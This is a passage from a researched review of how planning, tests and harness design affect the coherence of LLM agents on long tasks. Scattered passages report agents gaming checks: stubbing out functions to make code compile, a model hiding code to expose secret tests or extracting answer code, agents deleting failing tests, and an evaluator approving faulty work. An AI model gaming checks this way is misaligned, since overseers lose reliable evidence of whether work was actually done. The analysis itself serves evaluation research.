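METR measures the horizons of complete agents, so its results can't show how much of an agent's success comes from planning. To measure this, researchers have to give the same model the same tasks and change only whether, or how often, it writes a plan. Few experiments come close, because most also change something else, such as how much text the model writes or what it learned in training.

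### Planning never, sometimes or at every step

Paglieri and colleagues ran the most direct comparison, using two games that the agent plays in text. In Crafter, a simple relative of Minecraft, the player gathers materials, makes tools and tries to survive on a grid while unlocking up to 22 achievements. In Partially Observable Graph Search (POGS), the player must reach a target in a network but sees only the connections near its current position, so it can run into dead ends it could not foresee.

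The agent was Llama-3.3-70B without further training. One version only named its next action. The others also wrote a plan, either before every action or once every few actions, and kept it in their context until they wrote the next one. Each version played each game 100 times. These are the results for Crafter, where the maximum score is 1.

| When the agent plans | Score | Tokens written per game |
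| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every fourth action | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every action | 0.349 | 38,836 |

An intermediate planning frequency also worked best in POGS. The effect in Crafter is small, since 0.036 is less than one achievement out of 22. Planning before every action used 69 times as much text as never planning and performed almost no better.

Paglieri and colleagues counted how often agents in POGS returned to the place they had left two moves earlier. Agents that planned at every step did this most, and the researchers suggest that these agents kept changing their plans. Agents that never planned also backtracked often. Agents that planned only at some steps backtracked less and reached the target more often.

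The agent that never planned also wrote no reasoning, whereas the planning prompt allowed general reasoning about the task. Its lower score may therefore come from not thinking about the current situation rather than from not planning. A lack of reasoning can't explain why planning at every step did worse than planning at every fourth step, because the agent that planned at every step had the most opportunity to reason.

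The best planning frequency also depends on the model. Llama-3.1-8B became much worse at Crafter the more it planned. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in POGS when it never planned or planned about once per game, perhaps because the game was too easy to need a plan. Paglieri and colleagues describe the intermediate optimum as a consistent trend across models, but this result doesn't fit that trend well.

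### What a new plan costs

Paglieri and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple cost model. Let V(c, p) be the reward an agent can expect from context c if it follows plan p. The benefit of replacing the old plan p_old is the average, over the new plans the agent might write, of

V(c, p_new) − V(c, p_old)

The agent should write a new plan only if this benefit exceeds the cost, which has three parts:

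C_plan = C_tokens + C_latency + C_noise

The first is the computation needed to write the plan, and the second is the delay, which is zero in games that wait for the player. The third covers the harm from erratic behaviour when an agent replans often and badly. The researchers write it as

C_noise = k × f × (1 − Q)

where f is how often the agent plans, Q is the average quality of its plans and k is a constant. If Q is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, planning at every step costs 0.4k and planning at every fourth step costs 0.1k. An agent whose plans have a quality of 0.9 could plan at every step for the same 0.1k. Better planners should therefore be able to replan more often.

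The researchers never measured k or Q, so their results don't test the formula, though it offers an explanation for them. They use backtracking in POGS as a sign of instability, but it is an imperfect one because agents that never plan also backtracked a lot, even though the formula assigns them no instability cost.

Plans also become less useful as the situation changes, detailed ones usually faster than general ones. "Look for iron in the east" may stay useful for fifty moves, while a list of exact moves can fail as soon as a monster appears.

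### Training with and without the plans

Asking a model to plan only when necessary did not work, because it tended to plan either always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to decide for itself when to plan. They first recorded 1,024 Crafter games played by the 70B model, which wrote a plan every 2 to 12 steps. One copy of the small model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions. Another learned from the same games with the plans removed. The researchers then trained both copies, and two others that had skipped the imitation stage, by reinforcement learning.

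| Training of the 8B model | Never plans | Decides when to plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.274 | 0.210 |
| Imitation only | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 0.298 | 0.387 |

Planning helped the agent considerably when it had examples to imitate, but made it worse when it had none. With examples, the agent that planned also gained more from reinforcement learning. It ended slightly above the untrained 70B model's best score while writing 85% fewer tokens.

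The comparison between the two imitators favours the one trained on plans. The 70B model planned while playing, so its actions partly depended on its plans, and an imitator that sees only the actions has to copy choices without the reasons for them. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that plans help by explaining the actions. Games by a teacher that did not plan would have been a fairer source of examples for the imitator trained only on actions.

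In another experiment, the researchers penalised the trained agent for every token of planning. It planned less often and more briefly, but its score hardly changed. They suggest that it had begun to plan internally, as the Sokoban agent in Bush and colleagues' study did. If so, the written plans may have mattered mostly for helping the agent learn.

When a person supplied the plans, the trained agent collected a diamond, the hardest achievement in Crafter, which it never managed on its own. It succeeded after about 20 attempts. The agent could evidently carry out the individual steps, so it had failed partly for lack of a good enough plan. The agent completed only 20% of its own plans within 15 steps, as judged by a language model.

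### A separate model that writes the plan

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, trained a separate 8-billion-parameter model, EAGLET, to do the planning. EAGLET writes one plan before the task starts, and the executor model receives this plan with its instructions. The executor works in ReAct style, so it can still reason before each action.

To train the planner, the researchers had DeepSeek-V3.1 derive plans from example solutions. They discarded any plan that lowered the score of either a strong or a weak executor. In the reinforcement learning that followed, a plan earned nothing for an executor unless it raised that executor's score. If it did, the planner earned

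1.2^(n − m)

where n is the number of steps the executor took without the plan and m the number with it. A helpful plan that shortens a run from 12 steps to 9 earns 1.2³, or about 1.73.

The scores below are averages out of 100 over ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out simulated science experiments. The last column is the gain divided by the distance from a perfect score.

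| Executor | Without a plan | With EAGLET's plan | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5 | 59.4 | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 82.2 | 27% |
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 88.1 | 23% |

The gain from having a plan falls from 20 points to less than 4 as the executor gets stronger, but much of this drop occurs because a stronger executor has less room to improve. As a share of the remaining possible improvement, the gain falls more slowly.

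These gains don't come only from having a plan, because EAGLET had been trained on these environments and the three executors in the table had not. GPT-4.1's ALFWorld score rose from 75.5 to 79.5 when it wrote its own plan in advance, and to 84.0 when it used EAGLET's plan. So planning ahead accounted for slightly less than half of the improvement, and EAGLET's extra knowledge of the task accounted for the rest. But EAGLET's plans also helped a Llama model that had already been trained on these tasks through reinforcement learning, raising its average from 82.8 to 87.6.

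The ALFWorld and ScienceWorld tasks are short for a test of long-term coherence. GPT-5 needed an average of 11.4 steps without a plan and 9.4 with one.

*Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that a poor plan can be worse than none. The study used Llama-3.3-70B as both planner and executor on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on copies of websites such as Reddit and GitLab. The table gives the share of tasks completed with an executor without extra training and with one trained on about 2,000 examples of web actions.

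| Planner | Untrained executor | Trained executor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.9% | 37.0% |
| Untrained | 14.2% | 23.6% |
| Trained on 1,113 plans | 22.4% | 20.6% |
| Trained with about 15,000 additional plans | 29.6% | 43.6% |
| Also trained to write a new plan after every action | 44.2% | 53.9% |

An untrained planner raised the untrained executor's score but lowered the trained executor's by 13 points. Erdogan and colleagues think the trained executor did worse because the plans didn't match how the websites worked. With the best planner that wrote fixed plans, the trained executor completed only 11 more of the 165 tasks than it did alone, and that planner had been trained on far more examples than the executor. A model trained by reinforcement learning without a separate planner scored 49.1%, higher than any agent that used a fixed plan.

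The largest improvement came from replanning after every action, which Paglieri and colleagues had found harmful. Their cost model suggests one possible explanation, which is that a trained planner writes better plans and so loses less by changing them. The agent also learns important facts from websites during the task. For example, an agent asked to follow the top contributor to a project first has to find out who that is, so it can only put the person's name in a later plan.

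But when an agent replans after every action, it carries out at most one action from each plan. The plan then serves less as a route to follow than as a note that the agent rewrites before each move and that includes what it has learned. This supports thinking about the future at each step much more than committing to a sequence in advance. FLARE, the search method of Wang and colleagues, also commits to one action at a time, but it simulates outcomes, which these planners do not.

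### When the planner and executor disagree

Splitting the work between a planner and an executor creates a coordination problem that a single model doesn't have. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, asked planners and executors to report basic facts about the same observation, such as what was directly in front of the player. In one Sokoban game, the executor misread a box's position as one column too far right. It tried to follow the plan and pushed the box into a position that made the puzzle unsolvable.

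Even when Claude Opus 5 played both roles, its two reports differed at 26.5% of the handovers. Li and colleagues found at least one disagreement in 85% of failed runs. This does not establish a link between disagreement and failure, because if disagreements occurred independently at 26.5% of handovers, 84% of runs with six handovers would contain at least one, whether or not they failed.

The interventions are better evidence. Giving GPT-5.6 models the true facts about the game reduced disagreements from 61.9% of handovers to 7.3% and raised the success rate from 47.2% to 84.1%. Accurate facts would also help an agent that works alone, so agreement can't explain the whole gain. In a milder intervention, the two models were told only where their reports conflicted and were allowed to discuss it. This raised success from 38.6% to 54.4% in MiniGrid, a set of small navigation and puzzle tasks,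 without any outside information.

Li and colleagues also trained models of equal size on the same number of tokens, either as a single ReAct agent or as a planner and an executor. The split version did worse in all eight comparisons (four games at two model sizes). In Sokoban, the larger model scored 60.1% as a single agent and 50.7% when split. Training on examples in which the two roles agreed, or corrected a disagreement, raised the split version's score to between 67% and 68%. A separate planner can therefore help, but its benefit has to outweigh any loss caused by the separation itself.

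### Reasoning models that plan without being asked

Most of these experiments used models that answer directly or after brief reasoning. A current reasoning model may plan in its hidden thinking before each action, even if the prompt doesn't ask for a plan. If it does, the model plans in both conditions of an experiment that compares it with and without a written plan.

On Si and colleagues' three sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 52.3 with its hidden thinking switched off and 75.3 with it on. That 23-point gain is larger than the one EAGLET's plans gave any executor in the table. Some of the thinking must have gone into other things, such as interpreting the last observation, so we can't attribute the whole gain to planning. But an agent with its thinking on is clearly a poor example of an agent that doesn't plan.

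The contents of the thinking are also hard to check. Si and colleagues could not use GPT-5 to produce training examples because they had no access to its thinking. Switching the thinking off does not entirely solve the problem. When Paglieri and colleagues did this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model sometimes confused the marker for a plan with the markers it had learned to use for thinking.

A better experiment would vary both factors, running the same model with and without thinking and with and without a written plan. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) varies the first, giving models the same planning questions and system prompt with thinking off and on. It tests standalone questions, though, and an agent would need the same comparison over a whole run. If a written plan helped only with thinking off, a likely reason would be that the model already plans in its hidden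 thinking when thinking is on. If the plan helped in both cases, it would be adding something else, perhaps a reminder that remains after the harness deletes earlier thinking.

The comparisons by Li and colleagues on current models do not settle whether writing plans helps. Adding GPT-5.6-sol as a planner raised MiniGrid success from 31.4% to 38.6%, but the agent without a planner used only the weaker GPT-5.6-terra. The improvement may therefore come from the stronger model rather than from planning. On OSWorld, a set of 361 desktop computer tasks, the success rate of their full method was only about one percentage point higher than that of the better of ReAct and the ordinary planner and executor.

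### Whether language models can write valid plans

A written plan can help only if it is good enough to follow. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models. Its block-stacking problems have at most five blocks and need no more than 16 steps, but the models of the time could not reliably solve even simple ones. Some models solved none of the problems when the researchers disguised the names used in them.

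The tests by Corrêa and colleagues, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro rivalled conventional planners, used much harder problems. They covered 45 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block-stacking tasks with up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt at each task. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each model solved, first with ordinary names and then with random strings in their place.

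| Model or planner | Ordinary names | Random names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it regularly recognised four of the domains from their structure despite the random names, for example identifying Sokoban from the rules for pushing objects on a grid. In the other four, which it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer tasks with random names than with ordinary ones. Memory of well-known puzzles therefore can't explain most of its success.

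The totals combine domains with very different results. Gemini solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making and serving sandwiches, where the same few actions repeat, while the conventional planner Scorpion Maidu solved 23. But Gemini solved only 16 tasks with planetary rovers, compared with 31 for Scorpion Maidu, and 15 in Sokoban, compared with 22. The conventional planners also ran on a single processor core and often finished within seconds, whereas the language models needed far more computing power.

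GPT-5 wrote a valid plan with 1,729 steps for an elevator that had to take passengers to their floors. A system with a constant error rate would need about 99.96% accuracy per step to have an even chance of writing such a plan. This was the longest success among many attempts, and delivering one passenger doesn't undo the delivery of another. Still, it shows that a model can sometimes keep a very long sequence of actions consistent without feedback from the environment.

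The models in these tests received every rule and a complete description of the starting situation. An agent usually has to discover much of this while it works and notice when its plan no longer fits. Success at writing complete plans therefore doesn't show that a model can act well step by step. The agents that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested were much worse at acting, even though the rules were exact.

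## Long software projects held together by tests

Software development gives an agent more feedback on each step than almost any other kind of work. A compiler, which translates source code into a program the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the language. A type checker catches mistakes such as passing a name to a function that needs a number. Tests run the program and compare its behaviour with what the developers expect. These checks are usually quick and don't need a person, so if local constraints can keep an agent's work coherent for weeks, they are most likely to do so in software.

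### The test-and-repair loop

Most long coding runs repeat a cycle like this one:

1. The harness starts a new session, and the agent reads a progress file and the recent history of changes.
2. The agent picks one unfinished item, such as a missing feature or a failing test.
3. It changes the code.
4. It runs the compiler and the tests.
5. If something that used to work now fails, it repairs or reverts the change. Otherwise it saves the change.
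6. It records what it did, and the cycle starts again.

A new session removes the kind of earlier mistakes that made models less accurate in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum experiment. It also removes outdated information. *StateTape* (2026) points out that a coding agent's own edits change what its earlier observations mean, so a file it read an hour ago may have changed since.

Suppose a project has 500 tests, and the agent keeps a change only if every test that passed before still passes and at least one failing test now passes. Each change it keeps reduces the number of failing tests, so it can keep at most 500 changes before all the tests pass. This satisfies Bonet and Geffner's condition for not going in circles, even if the agent remembers nothing between sessions. But the agent may never find a change that qualifies, and it can still break behaviour that no test covers.

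The checks are local constraints, but the list of unfinished features is an explicit plan, even if it leaves the order open, because somebody wrote down the subgoals before the work began. A specification or an existing test suite resembles the floor plan that the termite-inspired robots carried, since it describes the finished result without listing the steps.

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness with both parts. In the first session, an "initializer" agent sets up the project and writes the feature list. In each later session, a coding agent makes some progress and leaves notes for the next one. According to Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer*, the list for a copy of the claude.ai website had more than 200 features, all marked as failing at first. This was meant to stop the agent from deciding too early that it had finished.

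In a follow-up post, Anthropic reports that agents still went off course on complex tasks and that their applications often looked impressive but had real bugs. The earlier harness also needed a detailed specification from the user. The new version has a planner that expands a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running application. Asked to build a program for making video games, a single agent produced a convincing interface, but the game's characters did not respond to the controls. The full harness produced a playable game at more than 20 times the cost.

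The engineer removed parts of the harness one at a time while using a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The generator did not need the work divided into short stages, and it worked coherently for over two hours without them. Without the planner, however, it built an application with fewer features. The planner had left out technical details because a mistake in them could have spread to everything built on them. In these runs, the plan mattered more for deciding what to build than for ordering the steps, although this is one engineer's judgement of a few projects.

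The evaluator still found gaps. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, the record button switched on and off without recording sound. The evaluator had needed several rounds of correction, because in early runs it found real faults and then approved the work anyway.

### Many agents working on the same code

In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, tested how far agents could get without a coordinator. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents wrote a compiler for the programming language C. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor.

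Each agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the project, usually choosing what Carlini calls the "next most obvious" problem. No agent assigned work to the others. Carlini specified some of the design in advance, but he put most of his effort into the tests and the way they reported results.

This worked well while there were many separate failing tests. When the agents reached the Linux kernel, though, they all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Sixteen agents were no more useful than one, because the only check was whether the whole kernel worked.

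Carlini solved this with GCC, a widely used C compiler. His harness compiled a random selection of most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's files. If it failed, the harness could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. Agents could then look for different bugs in different files. This method replaced a single test of the whole kernel with many local tests, but it required a compiler that already worked.

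The finished compiler still relied on GCC for an early stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage took up more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows 32. Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were still buggy. Even with every optimisation on, the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with optimisation off. New features and bug fixes frequently broke existing features, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks late in the project. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler system, was generally impressed when he reviewed the code.

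Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had less success with agents of equal status. Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) that the team first thought planning ahead would be too rigid. Agents claimed tasks through a shared file and locked it while they made changes. They often held the lock too long, and twenty agents did the work of two or three. Removing the locks solved that problem, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they could work for long periods without making progress.

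The team then gave the agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers completed them, and a judge decided after each cycle whether to continue. With this system, agents spent close to a week building a web browser with more than a million lines of code. In another run of over three weeks, they converted part of Cursor's own product to a different interface library. The result passed the early checks but still needed careful review.

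One likely reason equal agents worked for Carlini but failed at Cursor is that his test suites already divided the project into hundreds of small tasks, each with a clear end. His agents also got stuck when they ran out of such tasks. A good test suite may therefore replace part of what a planner does. But the two teams also used different models and built different things, and Cursor changed several parts of its system at once, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of planning.

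The browser also shows that the number of lines of code is a poor measure of quality. Lin says in *Towards self-driving codebases* that agents made the vast majority of the commits (saved changes), but that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected imperfections in its code.

### Copying a program that already works

Jarred Sumner had a much more complete specification when he moved Bun, a program for running and packaging JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with about 64 working at once at the peak. The computation would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

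The old program defined what almost every part of the new one should do. The existing tests were in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the Rust version. On one platform, the test suite had 60,624 tests and nearly 1.4 million individual checks.

Much of the planning for the translation took place before the main run. Sumner spent about three hours with the model working out how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and the model turned the discussion into a guide. Agents analysed how long each piece of data had to remain in memory. Sumner decided to keep the old architecture and translate everything at once, and he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

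One agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults without seeing its reasoning, and another applied their corrections. Once the agents had written all the code, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which became their next tasks. After fixing those, they worked on the failing tests. Within two days of the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files dropped from 972 to 23.

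The agents sometimes satisfied a check in the wrong way. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty ones. He stopped this by telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it. Early on, agents had also run version-control commands that interfered with one another's work.

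Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing the instructions when something went wrong. His project is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-specified job under this kind of supervision, but weaker evidence about what they can do alone. The resulting code is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files, including Bun's, in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

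### Faults that pass the checks

The Rust version passed every test on six platforms before Sumner merged it. He has since counted 19 known regressions and says all of them have been fixed.

One bug came from a small difference in how Zig and Rust handle assertions, which check that something is true. Zig runs the code inside an assertion in every version of the program, but the Rust command that replaced it runs only in versions for developers. An agent translated a line whose assertion also updated a list of files, so the released program no longer made that update. In another case, an agent left in a temporary value that reduced the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.

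Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, had raised this kind of concern in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), asking why anyone should trust a test suite with a million lines of new code when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. Part of the answer is that Rust's compiler catches many memory errors that tests miss. The tests also only had to detect differences from the old program, which is easier than what tests usually have to do, though the regressions show that they missed some of those differences. But Kelley goes too far in calling the code unreviewed, since agents reviewed every change and Sumner read much of the code himself.

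Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, objects more broadly in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy* (2026) that agents often fail without anyone noticing. They may delete a failing test or write the expected answer directly into the code, and later work builds on the fault. He says mutation testing usually reveals a high chance of such hidden faults.

Mutation testing makes small deliberate mistakes in a program and checks whether the tests fail. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50, and its tests use orders of £20 and £80. If the tool changes "more than £50" to "£50 or more", both tests still pass, so they miss the mistake. This measures the quality of the tests, so a gap in them doesn't prove that the program contains a fault. Gorman gives no figures for how often he found gaps or faults.

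He also says that Carlini's compiler and Cursor's browser "didn't work". That is hard to reconcile with the compiler's ability to build Linux and several large databases, even if it needed help from GCC. His claim that nobody has independently confirmed *reliable* long runs without supervision is harder to dismiss. The main accounts of these four projects come from companies that sell the models or the tools, and an engineer was watching the most successful project most of the time.

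The same problem makes agents hard to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of doing the task. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

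The model's estimated 50% time horizon depends enormously on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. A passing check is therefore poor evidence that an agent did the task if the agent could have passed the check without doing it.

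### Changes that make things worse first

A harness that accepts only improvements can also trap an agent at a local optimum, where every available change worsens the score even though better solutions exist further away. The Bun port would have failed under such a rule, because the old program passed all its tests and the first complete Rust translation did not compile. The agents could continue because Sumner had already decided to translate everything and changed the measure of progress from translated files to compiler errors and then to failing tests.

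*Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in the design of algorithms for computer systems. A common approach uses a language model to write variations of a program, runs each one and keeps those with the highest scores. This can discard a promising new design before anyone has had time to make it work.

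The Engram system lets an agent keep pursuing an idea despite poor early results. The agent forms a hypothesis, writes the code, runs an experiment and analyses what happened. When it finishes, it stores its code and results and adds its main findings to a shared digest. The next agent starts with an empty context and reads the digest first.

One task was to copy data between cloud data centres as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Engram's best solution cost $622, slightly less than the $626 of the best human design. But with OpenAI's o3, each run's best solution cost $662 on average over ten runs, so a typical run did not match the human design. Across nine problems, Engram beat OpenEvolve, a system that selects programs by score, on seven and matched it on two.

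These experiments compare whole systems, so they don't show how much of the gain came from tolerating temporarily worse results. Karimi and colleagues also tested Glia, whose agents can pursue an idea in the same way but don't share their findings. When the prompt gave no hint about strategy, Glia got stuck on the same family of designs as the systems that select by score, while Engram found others. Tolerating temporary setbacks was evidently not enough for Glia to find other designs, and Engram's shared record may explain why it did.

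A little planning by people also helped. The agents did best when people told them to treat the task as an optimisation problem and look for good approximations. Adding the complete mathematical formulation made no measurable difference.

### Requirements that the agent loses

Tests protect only the requirements that someone has written tests for. Other requirements exist only as instructions, such as a request to work on the main branch of the code. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) lists this example among agent failures and notes that agents can stop following earlier instructions as a task continues.

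*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) tested how well models follow instructions as a controlled debugging session gets longer. Among other things, the instructions required an incident number in every response and prohibited bullet points. At turn 13, Mistral Large 3 still included the incident number every time, but it used bullet points in 63% of its responses. Two other models also broke the prohibition more often as the context grew, while Gemma 4 31B always followed it. All four models almost always included a required status line.

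One possible reason is that the model can copy a required item from its earlier responses but has nothing to copy for a prohibition. A harness that checks only for required items would not detect the problem. However, the session was far shorter than the projects above, and a ban on bullet points matters much less than most software requirements.

Agents can also lose information when the harness summarises a long history. *T1* (2026), a paper on training command-line agents, reports a run in which 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed because of mismatched settings. The agents repeated finished work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. In an operations task, *The Missing Boundary* (2026) found no violations of the agent's restrictions when the shortened context included them, and an 87% violation rate when it left them out.

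A check that runs outside the model's context avoids this problem, because it works the same way however much the agent has forgotten. A developer can write such a check for a rule like "don't change the names of public functions", but it is much harder to write one for "keep the code easy to maintain". An agent can make the code slightly harder to maintain with every change while all the tests still pass.

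## Long tasks without automatic checks

Vending-Bench (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a long task in which no single step is especially hard, but no compiler or test suite catches mistakes. An agent runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run can exceed 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders they had placed, or got stuck in loops of irrelevant activity from which they rarely recovered.

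Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the breakdowns and the point at which the context window filled up, so a larger window that let the agents keep more information would probably not have prevented most of them. Slow feedback may have contributed, since a forgotten order has no visible effect until the machine is empty.

### Keeping to a goal under pressure

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents keep to their instructions when other people argue for a different goal. The agent manages a stock portfolio for a fictional firm. Its instructions might be to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, while clients and colleagues send emails that argue for higher profits but never directly tell it to change its goal. Each stock suits one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases show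 which goal it is following.

The drift score compares the agent's behaviour under pressure with its behaviour in a run without pressure. If the agent invests 80% of its available money in the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. The highest possible score is 1.

The researchers tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the prompt only stated the goal, all four drifted within 30 steps. Their scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Drift almost disappeared when the prompt called the assigned goal the agent's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. The stronger wording works as a local constraint rather than a plan, because it tells the agent how to settle each conflict between the goals but contains no future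 steps.

In a second experiment, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. These instructions amount to a short plan with two stages. Even with the stronger wording, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially when the profit stage lasted only 16 steps. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also drifted more as that stage grew longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, including those with a profit stage of 64 steps, or roughly 90,000 tokens.

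Arike and colleagues are too generous in describing Sonnet's adherence in the hardest setting as nearly perfect. They also measured drift through inaction, meaning the failure to sell the old stocks. With the longest profit stage and emails arguing for profit, Sonnet scored 0.72, which means the share of its portfolio in stocks it should have sold was on average about 72 percentage points higher than in the comparison runs. A check on each purchase would have found nothing wrong, because this drift came from stocks Sonnet failed to sell.

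The researchers replaced the profit stage with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions can't explain much of the drift. In another test, they cleared the agent's context at the end of the profit stage but kept its portfolio. Drift then no longer increased with the length of that stage. Most likely, the context fills up with examples of the agent seeking profit and the model continues the pattern, much as models in the running-sum experiment made more mistakes after seeing their own errors.

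A harness could address this failure by checking the fund's size after every step and telling the agent when to switch. That would turn the stored plan into a local rule, but the designer would have to know about the switch in advance. The experiment also provides little evidence about current models. Arike and colleagues consider their environment too simple to measure drift reliably in models as strong as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they didn't test any reasoning models.

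### Records that don't match the world

An agent can also keep the right goal but act on false beliefs, for instance by trying to sell goods that haven't arrived. *State Drift in Language-Conditioned Autonomous Agents* (2026) defines "state drift" as a lasting gap between an agent's written record and the actual situation. It measures the gap at each step as the share of facts that are missing from the record or recorded wrongly, then adds up these shares over the run.

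The concept is useful, but the preprint's evidence for it is weak. The experiments used one small model, Gemma 2B, in two simple text environments. In one of them, resources could change in ways the agent could not observe, so even an ideal agent's record would sometimes have been wrong. The preprint claims that the agent's reasoning stayed coherent while its record got worse, but it measured coherence by the length of the reasoning, and a long explanation can be incoherent. The cumulative total is also misleading, because it rises even if the record never gets worse. If one fact in ten is wrong throughout, the total is 1 after 10 steps and 10 after 100.

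*Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) offers a better comparison, between giving models a complete log of events and giving them only the resulting current state. With the state alone, a model ranked its options almost perfectly regardless of the log's length, scoring between 0.95 and 0.99, where 0.5 is chance. For the open model gpt-oss-120b, the state became clearly more useful than the log at about 1,024 events. Adding the log to the state made performance worse.

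The log contained everything the models needed to work out the state, but they had trouble using it. A record of the current state describes the present and leaves the choice of action open, so it isn't a plan. It gives a local rule the information it needs, as the disk positions did in MAKER's Hanoi prompts. In both cases, the state can be computed exactly from earlier events, which isn't possible for a business waiting for a supplier to reply to an email.

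### Wrong results carried forward

Data analysis makes the problem easier to see, because each answer may depend on calculations from many requests earlier. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) turns notebooks from the data science site Kaggle into 68 tasks averaging 33 requests each. The agent writes code in a session that keeps its earlier variables. In one task about Netflix, the user changes the definition of a long film in request 18, for that question only. In request 24, the user asks the agent to go back to the scores from request 12, from before the user introduced a penalty.

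Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the five models tested, with 48% of its answers correct. The models' average accuracy fell by almost 47 percentage points between the first and last tenths of a task. Part of this decline must come from the requests, since later ones more often combine or restore earlier results. One mistake can also count many times, because it makes every answer that depends on it wrong. So agents may not be making new mistakes much more often as they go on.

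The researchers attributed 52 to 69% of the errors, depending on the model, to the length of the task. The largest group consisted of steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong result from an earlier step. Forgetting was less common. Storing every result would therefore not have solved the main problem, because the agents were already reusing earlier results without detecting the wrong ones.

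Agents also took an average of 4.3 fewer steps per request near the end than at the beginning. This may be partly because they could reuse earlier code. Xu and colleagues suspect that the agents also checked their work less, which would give early mistakes more time to spread.

The researchers erased the agent's variables once during each task but kept the conversation. Later answers improved slightly in tasks where the agent had been doing badly or moderately well, but became considerably worse where it had been doing well, because the reset deleted correct work. The improvement is less certain because the researchers grouped the tasks by the agent's scores in the runs without a reset. Some tasks will have landed in the lowest group through bad luck and would have scored higher on a second attempt even without a reset. Grouping the tasks by their scores in a separate run would avoid this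 problem.

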